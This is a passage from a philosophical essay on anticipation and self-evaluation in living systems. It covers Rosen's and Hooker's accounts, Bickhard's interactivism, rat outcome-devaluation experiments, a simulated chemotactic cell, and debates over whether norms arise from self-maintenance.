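When the supply is constant, *k*₁[A₀] = *k*₂[A₁], so the third enzyme needs the rate *k*₃ = *k*₁[A₀]/*S*. If A₀ doubles, *k*₃ has to double too, after a short delay while A₁ builds up. The amount of A₀ therefore indicates in advance how much A₂ will form. But because A₀ alone sets the third enzyme's rate, if a mutation changed *k*₁, the level of A₂ would be wrong and nothing in the chain would correct it.

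Rosen would not take this as a reason to deny that the chain contains a model, since he says he is interested in model-based behaviour however the model arises and whether or not it is good. He is right that a bad forecast is still a forecast, but such a broad criterion makes anticipation extremely common. He finds model-based behaviour at every level from molecules upwards, and his daughter Judith Rosen describes life itself as anticipatory in the preface to the second edition.

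Christensen and Hooker ended their 2000 paper with a critical appraisal of Rosen. Hooker's short version of the objection is that Rosen's account would count a polymer as anticipating merely because it regenerates in cycles. He therefore restricts anticipation to autonomous systems, which have a self that can anticipate.

This criticism is not entirely fair to Rosen, because his preface defines the systems he studies by their predictive models, and it is far from obvious that a polymer has one. The complaint about breadth is still sound. Even Hooker's restricted notion covers every living cell, and if all organisms anticipate, anticipation can't help to tell a bumblebee from a bacterium. That may not matter to Rosen, who wanted to explain what distinguishes life from other matter, but it matters a great deal in judging self-direction.

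### Expectations that can turn out false

The enzyme chain can't register that its forecast was wrong. Bickhard puts this kind of error at the centre of his account of representation. In *Normativity*, Allen and Bickhard (2011) argue that an organism represents its surroundings by having indications of what interactions are possible in them. Many other theories treat a representation as an encoding, which stands for something as dots and dashes stand for letters in Morse code. Allen and Bickhard object that a code has to borrow its meaning from something that already has meaning, so it can't explain how meaning arises in the first place.

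Allen and Bickhard give the example of a frog that could flick its tongue and eat a fly, do the same with a worm, or hop into the water to escape a predator. Each indication of a possible interaction carries an assumption that the surroundings are right for it, and that assumption can be false. If the frog flicks its tongue at a drifting seed, the assumption that the seed is food is false. The frog can't check that separately, but it can register that the flick did not end in eating. They therefore distinguish truth and falsity, which concern the environment, from success and failure, which the organism receives as feedback.

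The account also covers lasting objects, which it treats as stable webs of possible interactions, many of which take several steps to reach. A child who knows about a toy block can turn it over to see the back, and each thing the child can do with the block leads to the others. Moving the block to another room preserves these possibilities, because the child can fetch it, but burning it destroys them.

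Allen and Bickhard claim that no other published model of representation allows for error that the organism itself can detect. This seems too strong, because the brain can also detect an error by comparing an emulator's forecast with the hand's actual position. Bickhard could answer that such an emulator is an instance of his account. Either way, requiring detectable error improves Hooker's definition, because it rules out the supermarket door and the enzyme chain.

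The criterion also rules out *E. coli*, though less obviously. Allen and Bickhard say that what the bacterium detects merely triggers its choice between swimming and tumbling. One could describe the earlier average in the cell's subtraction as a prediction that nothing will change, and the difference as a prediction error. But this "prediction" is the same whether the cell is about to swim or tumble. It doesn't indicate what either action will bring, so the difference can't show that an action has failed.

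### Telling anticipation from its imitations

The absence of a lag is weak evidence of anticipation on its own. In his introduction to Rosen's second edition, Mihai Nadin mentions recordings in which nerve cells in the retina anticipate moving stimuli. He adds that known features of retinal processing, such as automatic adjustment of sensitivity to contrast, suggest limits on which stimuli the cells can anticipate. A sensor can therefore make up for a delay without any expectation about what the animal's own action will achieve. To rule out plain feedback, an experimenter can measure the system's delay separately, then hide or stop the target and see whether the system acts as if the target had kept moving.

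Built-in sequences also produce false positives, because each step may suit what usually comes next. Soto-Astorga and Letelier point out that actions are ballistic, meaning that once the first small step begins, the rest must run to completion, and each step brings about the next. They hold that the internal processes sustaining such a sequence are already running ahead of the surroundings. As a test of anticipation, this is too generous. A washing machine rinses before it spins, but it would still spin if someone removed the clothes after the rinse.

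Changing the circumstances partway through a wash will show that a washing machine does not anticipate, but the same kind of test can mislead with an animal. If a frog's tongue moves too fast for correction, the strike will continue whatever the insect does. Any anticipation would be in the aim. According to Nadin, research on prediction describes the frog as filling a gap in its information to determine where its tongue will catch the insect. The test should therefore vary the insect's speed *before* the strike. If the frog aims further ahead of faster insects, the strike involves a forecast, even though the frog cannot correct it once it begins.

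Learned behaviour may not involve anticipation. A mosquito that avoids an odour after a series of blows may expect another blow, or the odour may simply have become unattractive. The experiments by Vinauger and colleagues don't separate these possibilities. Psychologists do so in other animals by changing the value of an outcome after the animal has learned how to get it. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food pellets, and the same pellets then make it ill in a different cage. If it presses less when it is returned to the lever, before it gets another pellet from it, its pressing depended on what it expected to get. If it presses as often as before, the pressing was probably a habit. The same doubt applies to the bumblebee that returns to flowers which have given good nectar, so the evidence that it meets Hooker's first criterion is weaker than his confidence suggests.

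Lifting provides the clearest everyday evidence of anticipating an interaction. Someone who picks up an empty milk carton they believe is full will jerk it into the air. They set the force before the carton left the table, so feedback about its weight can't explain how hard they lifted. If the same person lifts a carton gently when they know it is empty, a fixed sequence of movements can't explain it either. They were also wrong about the result of their own action, and they notice the error at once.

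A search for a separate model inside the system can produce false negatives. Christensen and Hooker hold that anticipation starts out vague, implicit and tied to its context, and becomes explicit only as the system constructs models. Stepp and Turvey (2009), in *On strong anticipation*, examine a related distinction by Daniel Dubois, who organises conferences on anticipatory computing. In his terms, anticipation is weak when it relies on a model, roughly as in Rosen, and strong when the system uses itself to construct its future states. A pair of coupled physical systems shows how the second kind could work. Let a leader change according to *x*′ = *f*(*x*), and let a follower obey the same law with a correction:

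*y*′(*t*) = *f*(*y*(*t*)) + *K*[*x*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − *τ*)]

The correction compares the leader's present state with the follower's state a time *τ* ago. If the follower is ahead by *τ*, the two are equal, so the correction is zero and the follower stays ahead. Whether it reaches this state depends on *f*, *K* and *τ*. No part of the follower contains a forecast, although one could say that the whole follower is a model of the leader, since both obey *f*. If something suddenly pushes the leader off course, the follower will go wrong in much the same way as the predicting pursuer does when its target turns. Behavioural tests can therefore detect anticipation that inspecting the parts would miss.

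Behavioural tests produce false negatives when nothing in the task is predictable. A pursuer that extrapolates its target's path has no advantage if the target changes direction at random every tenth of a second, and it will often do worse than one that merely follows. An experimenter who tested both pursuers only on such a target would conclude that neither anticipates, or that the follower does and the extrapolator doesn't.

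## How to judge whether a system evaluates its own actions

Hooker's second capacity requires a system to register whether the results of its interactions are good or bad for it. Checking those results against its expectations is not enough. A frog that flicks its tongue at what looks like a fly and catches an equally nourishing beetle has made a false prediction, but nothing has gone wrong for it. An animal can also correctly predict that a thorn will hurt it. To find this capacity, one has to look for something inside the system that varies with how well its interactions go for it and that affects what it does next.

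### Hunger as a surrogate

According to Hooker, a living system's ultimate standard is whether it continues to exist as that individual, though philosophers dispute whether all standards must come from this one. Animals measure their actions against it indirectly, using internal signals, called surrogates, that stand in for how their self-maintenance is going. Hunger, for example, signals a threat to self-maintenance, and satiation signals that the threat has ended.

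Hooker calls signals such as hunger partial and indirect. Hunger is partial because it concerns only food, so a well-fed animal can still be bleeding to death. It is indirect because, in his account, it measures blood sugar, which is only one sign of whether the body is keeping itself going.

A surrogate is useful because it comes early. Suppose an animal starves after ten days without food and may need three days to find a meal. Hunger that begins on the first day leaves it plenty of time, but if hunger began on the eighth day, it would often come too late.

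Hooker also allows for more general signals, such as aches, fears and feelings of well-being, which reflect some larger part of the animal's functioning. A general feeling of illness can alert the animal to a problem it has no specific signal for, such as a new disease. But it gives less guidance than thirst does, because it doesn't point to any particular remedy.

### The norm matrix

An animal's norm signals often conflict, so it needs priorities among them. A hungry cheetah, for example, may delay the chase to creep closer, or abandon the hunt to protect her cubs. Hooker calls the whole set of signals, inborn and learned, together with these priorities, the norm matrix.

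An experimenter could look for priorities by putting two signals in conflict. Suppose food lies beyond a strip of uncomfortably hot floor. Animals that last ate four hours ago turn back at the strip, while animals that last ate a day ago cross it but turn back if the experimenter makes the floor hotter. Crossing then depends on both hunger and pain, so the animal must combine the two signals. If every animal turned back from the slightest heat, however hungry it was, a fixed reflex would explain the result just as well as priorities would.

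A system can extend its norm matrix by acquiring new norms, as a young cheetah does when it learns how close to get before breaking cover, or by reprioritizing the norms it has. Its signals can also become more explicit and more finely divided. Hooker calls this normative articulation, the third of his measures of anticipation. Three on-off signals can distinguish up to 2³ = 8 conditions, compared with two for a single signal. A cheetah that registers only that it is still hungry knows that the hunt failed. If it also registers that it started too far away, it has some idea of what to change.

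None of these extensions is necessary for evaluation as such. Hooker's bumblebee evaluates flowers by norms that it can't extend.

### Why the evaluation has to reach the system

A teacher who marks an exam but never shares the results has evaluated the student, but the student can't use the marks to do better next time. Similarly, a biologist's score of how well an animal forages can't guide the animal's next attempt unless something in the animal varies with the score. This is true even if the score is accurate and uses the animal's own survival as its standard.

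Allen and Bickhard draw a related distinction between function and success. They call a bacterium's swimming up a sugar gradient appropriate because it helps to maintain the bacterium, even if nothing in the bacterium registers this. Only animals like the frog receive success and failure as feedback, which Allen and Bickhard tie to learning. They argue that a mind can't passively absorb knowledge from the world, so a learner without foresight has to try variations and keep the ones that work. To do that, it needs some way of finding out which ones worked.

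Death can't supply this information to the individual, because an animal that dies has no next attempt to guide. Hooker describes evolution as a cycle of variation, selection and retention. In the simplest Darwinian case, mutation produces variants, death or failure to reproduce selects among them, and the population's genes retain the result, so death can guide a population. On Hooker's account, self-directed learning brings the same cycle inside the organism. Norm signals can then guide an animal within its lifetime, because a failed hunt leaves the cheetah hungry and able to hunt differently the next day.

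Arnellos, Spyrou and Darzentas (2009), in *Towards the naturalization of agency based on an interactivist account of autonomy*, make a similar demand of meaning. They hold that it must be linked to the agent's own functional structures if it is to be more than something an observer ascribes. For evaluation, the demand comes down to two causal links: the outcome has to affect a signal in the system, and the signal has to affect what the system does. Neither link requires the system to be conscious. (Whether a reward that a designer supplies to a machine can count as the machine's own evaluation is a further problem.)

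### A simulated cell that steers by its metabolism

In the standard account of chemotaxis, *E. coli* responds to the chemicals that bind to its receptors, whatever those chemicals do inside the cell. In *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) simulated a cell that has no receptors and moves according to how well its metabolism is working.

The metabolism amounts to one overall reaction:

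material + source of energy → catalyst + waste

The catalyst speeds up the reaction that produces it, so it builds up as long as supplies last. It also decays, so without supplies the metabolism runs down. Like *E. coli*, the cell runs and tumbles, with a certain chance of tumbling at each step. If *c* is the concentration of catalyst and *k* a constant, then:

chance of tumbling = *k* × *c*

Suppose, for illustration, that a starving cell has a 2% chance of tumbling at each step and a well-fed cell has a 50% chance. The starving cell will run for an average of 49 steps between tumbles, and the well-fed cell for one. Cells therefore wander until they reach a place that feeds them, then mostly stay there. Egbert and his colleagues call this method selective stopping. It is cruder than the comparison over time that *E. coli* uses.

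They spread 100 cells over a square 200 units wide and varied the surroundings in six experiments:

| Surroundings | What the cells did |
|---|---|
| One source of nutrients | Gathered around it |
| The same source, with other usable nutrients everywhere | Largely failed to gather |
| Two sources, then a chemical that stops cells using one of them | Left that source and stayed at the other |
| Nutrients everywhere, then a metabolic poison in one area | Moved away from the poison |
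| A source that cells can use only after picking up a compound elsewhere | Gathered there only if they had picked up the compound |
| Two nutrients in crossed gradients, plus a poison | Gathered where the combination kept metabolism going |

The third experiment matters most for evaluation. The nutrients around the cells stayed the same throughout, but their effect on the cells changed, and the cells' behaviour changed with it. The signal that governs the cells' movement therefore reflects the result of an interaction and not just the presence of a chemical. The experiment also shows that an observer's score can differ from a system's own signal. Egbert and colleagues plotted the cells' distance from each source. An observer who scored the cells by their closeness to the blocked source would conclude that they got worse, even though they were leaving a place that no longer fed them.

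The level of catalyst influences which of two activities the cell performs next. A candle flame's heat can't guide the flame in this way, because the flame has no second activity to switch to.

A signal from the cell's own metabolism works even in conditions the cell's ancestors never met. Egbert and colleagues imagine two compounds that are each poisonous alone but nourishing together. A cell that steers by its metabolism would stay near the mixture and move away from either compound alone, whereas a cell that steers by receptors would need special machinery to do the same. *Behavioral metabolution*, by Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, describes the coupling of metabolism and behaviour as an "intrinsic evaluation" of a new situation.

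The simulation proves only that such a cell is possible. Its designers chose the reaction rates by hand to produce the effects they wanted, the cells use no energy to move, and the food never runs out. They also concede that the cells could gather at food even if the catalyst did not produce itself, so gathering at food is not enough to show that a system maintains itself.

Real bacteria provide better evidence. In *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the metabolism of one attractant removes the attraction to that chemical and to no other. A cell can have a graded signal of how well its metabolism is working long before it dies, so Hooker's claim that life or death is the only measure of success in a single cell looks too strong.

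Still, the simulated cell evaluates its situation more than its actions. Its catalyst would build up in the same way whether it swam to food or a current carried it there. The constant *k* also stays the same regardless of how well the cell has fared. The model therefore shows evaluation in a minimal form, but not self-direction.

### Outcome devaluation as a test

Animals are harder to judge than a simulation because their norm signals aren't written out in equations. Blocking hunger doesn't help much, since it may simply stop the behaviour. Researchers on animal learning instead use outcome devaluation, the test in which a rat falls ill from the food it has worked for. This test changes the value of that one food but leaves the animal hungry.

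Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type that did not depend on pressing. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. In the test, the lever no longer produced anything. In both experiments, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

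The control group matters because illness might make any rat less active. Both groups had been ill, and later tests confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong. It also matters that the lever gave no food, because getting the spoiled food after each press could have directly discouraged the rats from pressing. Without it, they had to rely on what they had learned at different times about the lever and the food.

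A simple formula shows why this is a test of evaluation as well as anticipation:

value of pressing = chance that a press brings food × value of the food

Suppose a tenth of a rat's lever presses bring food, and illness lowers the value of the food from 1 to −0.5. The value of pressing then falls from 0.1 to −0.05, although the chance of food that the rat learned in training hasn't changed. A system that predicted the same chance of food but had no access to the food's new value would have no reason to change its behavior.

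In a later study, *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), experimenters gave rats 15 grams of sucrose pellets for 30 minutes and then injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, at 20 millilitres per kilogram of body weight. Control rats received ordinary salt solution. The experimenters repeated this on three days before testing the rats without food. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025) uses two foods and devalues only one of them, over five two-day cycles, so that each rat serves as its own control.

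#### When the new value reaches the action

An aversion does not always affect lever pressing immediately. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) recounts earlier experiments in which rats became ill once after drinking sucrose. The rats pressed the lever less only if they had a chance to taste the sucrose again before the test. The illness had already affected them, but they apparently had to find out that sucrose now tasted bad before this could change their lever pressing. The learning researcher Robert Rescorla found that responding dropped without a second taste, which seemed to contradict this.

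Balleine and colleagues suspected the difference depended on how close each action was to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sucrose, pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, or the reverse. Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately after the sucrose session, and eight received it six hours later, too late to link it with the drink. In a 30-minute test the next day, the rats treated immediately performed the second action less than the others, but the groups did not differ on the first action. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sucrose again after their illness also cut back on the first action.

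The second taste is therefore better evidence of evaluation than the immediate drop. Balleine and colleagues attribute the immediate drop to Pavlovian learning, in which cues close to the food become somewhat attractive or unpleasant themselves. A rat could avoid such cues without judging what its action achieves, but the action further from the food depended on how the rat had experienced the outcome.

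#### What a habit does and doesn't show

Some lever pressing continues after the food it earns has been devalued. In a passage quoted in the lecture slides *minor action puzzle*, Dickinson recalled that he and his colleague had noticed such presses and suspected they were habits. In the theory that grew out of this work, a goal-directed action depends on the current value of its outcome, while a habit is triggered by a situation regardless of that value. The same lever press can be either, depending on the animal's training. Dickinson (1985), in *Actions and habits*, argued that long training produces habits because the animal stops experiencing any connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets. A rat that always presses at the same rate never finds out what would happen if it pressed less.

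The test therefore evaluates only one action at one stage of training, so a negative result doesn't show that an animal lacks norm signals. A habit usually forms through earlier rewards, and bad results can still weaken it. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* (2013), for example, rats kept pressing a lever for a food that had made them ill while no food arrived. When the lever produced the food again, the rats that had received only saline pressed less than controls without the aversion.

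Testing Hooker's second capacity this way adapts the procedure to a new use. The procedure suits animals that work for a particular outcome, but it needs some equivalent of the illness, meaning a way to make an outcome bad for the system without changing what it expects to happen.

### Signals that change nothing

A signal can track a system's success perfectly without playing any part in how the system evaluates its actions. In the simulated cell, the metabolism produces waste whenever it produces catalyst. An observer looking for something that rises when the cell is doing well might pick the waste. But the chance of tumbling depends only on the catalyst, so changing the amount of waste but not the catalyst would not affect how the cell moves. An observer can avoid this mistake by changing the suspected signal and checking whether behaviour changes too. Hooker makes a similar point about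 correspondence between an organism and its surroundings, which can be trivial or even result from damage, as when sunburn matches the strength of the sun.

In animals, a signal can guide one action without affecting another. In *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting* (2020), rats that could choose between a lever for cocaine and a lever for saccharin, an artificial sweetener, mostly chose saccharin. The experimenters then paired saccharin with illness over three days. The rats' intake fell from 26.9 to 4.3 millilitres, so they had clearly registered that saccharin was now bad for them. But when they returned to the levers, with neither reward available, they still pressed the saccharin lever more, as rats without the aversion did. The rats were evaluating saccharin when they drank but not when they pressed the lever, so observing only one of these actions would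 lead to a wrong conclusion about the other.

### Surrogates that have come apart

The same study illustrates the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that the rats were not evaluating because their evaluation was inaccurate. Sweetness normally indicates sugar, but the saccharin they worked for is sweet and provides no energy. The rats were still evaluating, even though sweetness misled them about nourishment.

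Outcome devaluation depends on such errors. The lithium chloride makes the rats ill, and the pellets are as nourishing after the injections as before. If a norm signal had to be accurate, we would have to deny that the rats evaluate the pellets, even though the experiment shows that they do. Whether a system's evaluations track what keeps it going is a separate question from whether it evaluates at all, and needs its own evidence.

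Bacteria show why the separation still leaves hard cases. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't metabolise and ignores some that it can. Later researchers have disputed part of this, since they found that glycerol attracts it, whereas Adler had found no attraction. But if the receptors' response is a surrogate for food, the unusable attractants show that the surrogate can be wrong. *A. brasilense*, by contrast, isn't attracted to chemicals that resemble its attractants but that it can't metabolise.

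The rat that overvalues saccharin has a second signal, nausea, that can correct its attraction to sweetness by making the taste repulsive. The receptor mechanism of *E. coli* gives it no comparable way to detect that an attractant has been useless, which is a reason to treat the receptor response as a sensor reading rather than an evaluation. Having several signals therefore gives a system some protection against a misleading surrogate, although the rat can also associate nausea with the wrong food, as it does in all of these experiments.

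A cell that steered only by its metabolism would avoid misleading surrogates, but it could respond to a poison only after the poison had started to harm it. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, used a simulation to compare cells that respond only to their surroundings with cells that respond only to their metabolism. In some situations, each kind failed to do what would have prolonged its survival. A simple switch between the two sensitivities was enough to combine them effectively.

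## Whether a system's standards must come from keeping itself in existence

Hooker treats hunger as a stand-in for a more basic standard, whether the animal stays alive. Other theorists base the standard on evolutionary history or on whatever end the animal pursues, and some biologists doubt that research needs the idea of an organism's agency at all. The disagreement affects which systems count as having their own standards. If standards have to come from self-maintenance, a machine that people power and repair has none, however well it corrects its mistakes.

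### Why survival might be a standard

The interactivist argument starts from the fact that a cell, unlike a rock, has to work continually to hold together. Some processes in the cell help with this and others hinder it, and this difference doesn't depend on an observer. In *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function* (2002), Christensen and Bickhard call a process useful to a system when it contributes to the system's autonomy, and they treat such contributions as the basic case of serving a function.

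On this view, a norm is a kind of limit. Heartbeat, cellular metabolism and bodily movement are a rough example, since each continues only while the other two stay within certain ranges. The heart brings nutrients to the cells, the cells power the heart and the other muscles, and the muscles bring in air and food. The whole lasts while each process stays within the range the others need, and starts to break down when one doesn't. These ranges set a standard for each process, and they come from how the system works, so no designer is needed.

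In Christensen and Bickhard's account, an autonomous system holds together as a whole, and processes within it do the work that this takes. Holding together and doing work can each occur alone. A rock holds together without doing any work, and a petrol engine does work that doesn't help hold the engine together. Both are physical conditions that can be described without reference to good or bad, so the definition doesn't assume the standards it is meant to explain, even though "keeping itself going" sounds like a goal.

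It is less clear how much self-maintenance a system needs before it has norms. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the squeal feeds itself, but Christensen and Bickhard discount this because the amplifier does almost everything needed to sustain it. A candle flame does more to keep itself going, and Allen and Bickhard say that any system that contributes to its own maintenance has a "normative stake in its own existence". For a flame, this means only that it can go out and that some of what it does helps to prevent that. The claim sounds stronger than this, and many people will find it hard to accept of a flame.

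### Selection history as a rival source

The dominant account of biological function, called the selected-effects or etiological account, instead defines a part's function by its history, as the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander are among the philosophers who developed this account. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but their function is to pump, because pumping helped their owners' ancestors survive and reproduce. A heart that can't pump is therefore defective, even if it has never worked.

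Christensen and Bickhard object that if functions depend on a history of selection, they have no causal effect. Millikan accepts that an accidental molecule-for-molecule double of an organism would have no functions, because it would have no such history. Yet the double's heart would pump just as well as the original's, so having a function would make no difference to what a heart does.

A defender of the historical view can answer that many useful categories depend on history. A perfect forgery buys as much as a genuine banknote, and we still want to know which is which. This seems right about hearts and banknotes, but it helps less with self-direction. An evaluation can guide a system only by affecting it, and the successes of a cheetah's ancestors can affect the cheetah only through how it is built now. An exact double with no ancestors would also get hungry, hunt, fail and learn from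 failing.

Christensen and Bickhard also argue that the account is inconsistent. Selection favours mutations that are useful to the organism, and "useful" is already a normative word, so selection can't be the original source of norms. This is probably their weakest argument. A mutation spreads if its carriers leave more surviving offspring, and we can count offspring without making a normative judgement.

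Christensen and Bickhard's complaint about the severity of failures is stronger. Heart failure kills, whereas a shortsighted monkey may get by if it listens more carefully and stays close to its companions. If we judge parts only by what they were selected to do, the heart and the eyes have both failed, and we can't rank one failure as worse. Christensen and Bickhard can rank failures by how many other processes depend on the one that has stopped. If a defender of the selection account replies that selection for working hearts was stronger than selection for sharp sight, Christensen and Bickhard answer that this still describes the ancestors' circumstances and not the monkey's.

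Blood circulation is a hard case for both accounts. It depends partly on the calf muscles, which is why passengers who sit still on long flights can develop clots. Calf muscles clearly help move blood, but it is hard to say whether selection ever favoured them *for* doing so. If circulation fails, however, the selected-effects account can be used to identify which part is defective. For Christensen and Bickhard, the basic dysfunction is that cells are not getting what they need, and they leave open what it is for a particular part to *have* a function. They expect selection history to contribute to the answer, so the two accounts are partly answers to different questions.

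### Three conditions for being an agent

In 2009 three researchers in cognitive science turned the idea of self-generated norms into a definition that one can check case by case. According to Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, an agent has to meet three conditions:

1. **Individuality.** The system marks itself off from its surroundings through its own processes, without an observer to draw the line.
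2. **Interactional asymmetry.** The system, and not just its environment, adjusts the terms on which the two interact.
3. **Normativity.** It makes these adjustments according to a norm that its own organisation generates or sustains.

A gas in a bottle fails the first condition, individuality, because only the bottle holds it together. A kitten being warmed by its mother is an individual, and the warmth meets one of the kitten's own norms, but the mother is the one acting. Someone with Parkinson's disease produces their own tremors, but the tremors don't follow any norm of theirs. A bacterium that steers by its metabolism meets all the conditions.

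The second condition took the most work. Barandiaran and colleagues considered defining the active party as the one that supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still acting. Statistical measures of influence fail too. A person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in almost the same way for most of the descent. Their solution uses three equations:

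d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*

Here *S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of the environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and environment influence each other. The third is asymmetrical because, during some interval *T*, the system changes *p*, the part of those conditions within its reach. The diver's leap replaces standing on rock with free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down. The three authors admit that this account of asymmetry is incomplete, but it places the diver's action at the moment of jumping, as common sense does.

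Their definition and Hooker's notion of self-directedness overlap without coinciding:

| | Agent (2009 definition) | Self-directed system (Hooker) |
|---|---|---|
| Must it help to sustain itself? | Yes | Yes |
| Must it be alive? | No | Yes, apart from some organisations |
| Must it anticipate its interactions? | No | Yes |
| Must it revise how it acts? | No | Yes |
| What does one judge? | One kind of interaction at a time | The organism |

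The definition requires a system to do less. A bacterium qualifies without learning anything, so the definition comes closer to what Hooker calls an agent. It is also less strict about what the system consists of, since the processes that sustain one another may be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits. Barandiaran and colleagues say explicitly that an agent need not metabolise. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran 2025) still begins with self-maintaining protocells and follows agency from there up to human autonomy.

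The definition is stricter in two respects. First, it applies to a particular interaction, so the same person can be an agent when diving but not when trembling. This is better than classifying whole animals as agents or non-agents, because rats can evaluate a sweetener when they drink it yet ignore its value when they press a lever for it. Second, the definition excludes regulation by an internal controller that applies a fixed norm regardless of what the rest of the system is doing. Barandiaran and colleagues regard such a controller as an external constraint, even if it is inside the body. Hooker's three capacities don't exclude this kind of regulation.

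### Salmon, hunger strikers and firms

Pacific salmon stop feeding when they return to fresh water. They swim upstream on their reserves, leap at waterfalls until they clear them, spawn, and die soon afterwards. If a salmon's only standard were its own survival, every salmon that swam upstream would be making a mistake. Yet the fish keeps correcting its course towards the spawning ground, and we normally take such behaviour as a sign that an animal has a goal.

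Christensen and Bickhard could reply that spawning serves the species, because they count species as autonomous systems that hold together through reproduction. But the salmon would then be working to a standard that belongs to the species, whereas the argument was that a system's standards come from its own organisation. A defender could instead say that getting enough oxygen and avoiding bears are the salmon's own standards but spawning is not. Then no experiment on the fish could show that it directs its own journey upstream, because a definition would already have settled what looks like a factual question.

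The selected-effects account applies easily to salmon, because selection favours survival only as far as it helps reproduction. If one fish dies after leaving ten surviving offspring, and another breeds three times and leaves two each time, selection favours the first by ten to six.

People who die for a cause are a problem for both accounts. A prisoner on hunger strike feels hunger, understands what it means, and refuses food because she wants her fellow prisoners released. She may judge the strike a success even as it kills her. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for norms that belong to psychological or cultural forms of life, and an agent can act to preserve an identity other than its biological one. Perhaps the striker would stop being the person she takes herself to be if she gave in. But her death ends that person too, so preserving that identity can't be her only aim.

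A better reply is that standards must originate in self-maintenance but need not promote it. Humans survive by learning from one another what to care about, and some of what they learn to care about can later matter more to them than survival. The young cheetah's rule about how close to creep grew out of hunger in a similar way, although it never conflicted with the cheetah's survival.

This is probably the best answer available, but it is in tension with Christensen and Bickhard's reason for rejecting selection history. It makes the striker's standard count because of how she acquired it, whereas they argued that a history makes no causal difference in the present. An exact double of the striker with no past would refuse food just as firmly.

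Firms and cities pose the opposite problem because they seem to maintain themselves but may have no point of view. A firm spends its income on wages, materials and repairs, which bring in more income, and it can outlast everyone who works for it. Hooker is willing to count some firms and cities as autonomous, and Christensen and Bickhard also list cities. A falling cash balance can work rather like hunger when it leads a firm to look for new customers.

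The boundary of a firm is hard to find, though. In the 2009 definition, a process belongs to the individual if it depends on another process in the network and supports one. Suppose a company makes brakes for a single car manufacturer, which has no other brake supplier. Each would run down without the other, so they may form one individual even though they are legally registered as two companies. We can't use legal registration to decide, because Barandiaran and colleagues want an identity that doesn't depend on observers.

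Even an organisation that maintains itself may have other standards. Producers sometimes set up a company to make one film and then close it. A charity that exists to wipe out a disease ought to shut down if it succeeds. Both organisations guide their decisions by a standard that their own survival doesn't satisfy.

### Can persistence ground a norm at all?

In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda finds the same gap in everyday behaviour. An animal may try to catch a particular insect, or to cool down slightly, and it won't die if it fails. Fulda concludes that accounts based on self-maintenance misidentify goals and make failure all-or-nothing.

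The second charge seems unfair. According to Christensen and Bickhard, a mild dysfunction narrows the range of circumstances in which an animal can survive. Suppose a well-fed animal can survive a night at −20 °C and a thin one only down to −10 °C. Each missed meal moves the animal a little closer to the thin one's condition, so it can fail by degrees long before it dies. Barandiaran and colleagues likewise say that an imbalance can matter to an agent without directly threatening its existence.

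Fulda's other objection is harder to answer. When we say that an animal has a goal, we imply something about what it would have done in other circumstances. A cheetah whose goal is to catch a gazelle, for example, would have turned left if the gazelle had jumped left. If we learn only that some activity helps keep an animal alive, we don't know whether the animal would have found another way had that one failed. Fulda therefore treats goals as patterns in how an organism deals with its surroundings, and leaves it to theories of self-maintenance to explain what physically makes such patterns possible.

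Needing something is also different from having it as a standard. Every car journey needs fuel, but hardly anyone drives for the sake of fuel. Likewise, an animal has to be alive to do anything, but it doesn't follow that survival is the standard for everything it does. Interactivists can reply that a car doesn't make its own fuel, whereas an organism exists only because of what it does. This difference explains why survival is not just one more thing that organisms happen to bring about, but it still leaves room for other kinds of standards.

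A more general doubt goes back to David Hume, who argued that one can't derive how things ought to be from how they are. Bickhard (2004) replies that the argument depends on a narrow view of definition. Many definitions are abbreviations, as "bachelor" is short for "unmarried man". If all definitions worked like that, we could translate any conclusion containing "ought" back into the plain facts we started with, and nothing normative would remain. But the axioms of geometry fix what "point" and "line" mean through the relations between them, without providing a phrase that could replace either word. So we can introduce a new kind of term that isn't shorthand for old ones. If Bickhard is right, Hume's argument doesn't rule out norms that arise from physical processes, though one would still have to show that they arise from a system's keeping itself in existence.

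The answer depends largely on what one means by a norm. In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett traces Di Paolo and his colleagues' interest in norms to a 2002 paper by Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela, and finds a problematic ambiguity in how this school defines value and normativity. It helps to separate what a system needs from what it treats as a standard. A tumour needs a good blood supply, and in that sense a good blood supply is good for it, even if nobody approves of tumours and nothing in the tumour registers the need.

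Self-maintenance can ground norms of the first kind, and the asymmetry between lasting and falling apart makes them more than an observer's invention. An animal's standards often track what it needs to survive, as hunger does. But the salmon and the hunger striker act on standards that conflict with their own survival, so the argument gives good support to the claim that self-maintenance is one source of standards, but little support to the claim that it is the only one.

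### Explanations that do without self-maintenance

Biologists and philosophers can also explain goal-directed behaviour without appealing to what a system needs. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, argue that a larger external structure, which they call a field, always guides a goal-directed thing. For example, a dung beetle hurries away from the dung pile in a straight line before other beetles can steal its ball, and it finds its line again after going around a stone. The pattern of polarised light in the sky guides it. When experimenters blocked beetles' view of the sky with small shields, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile.

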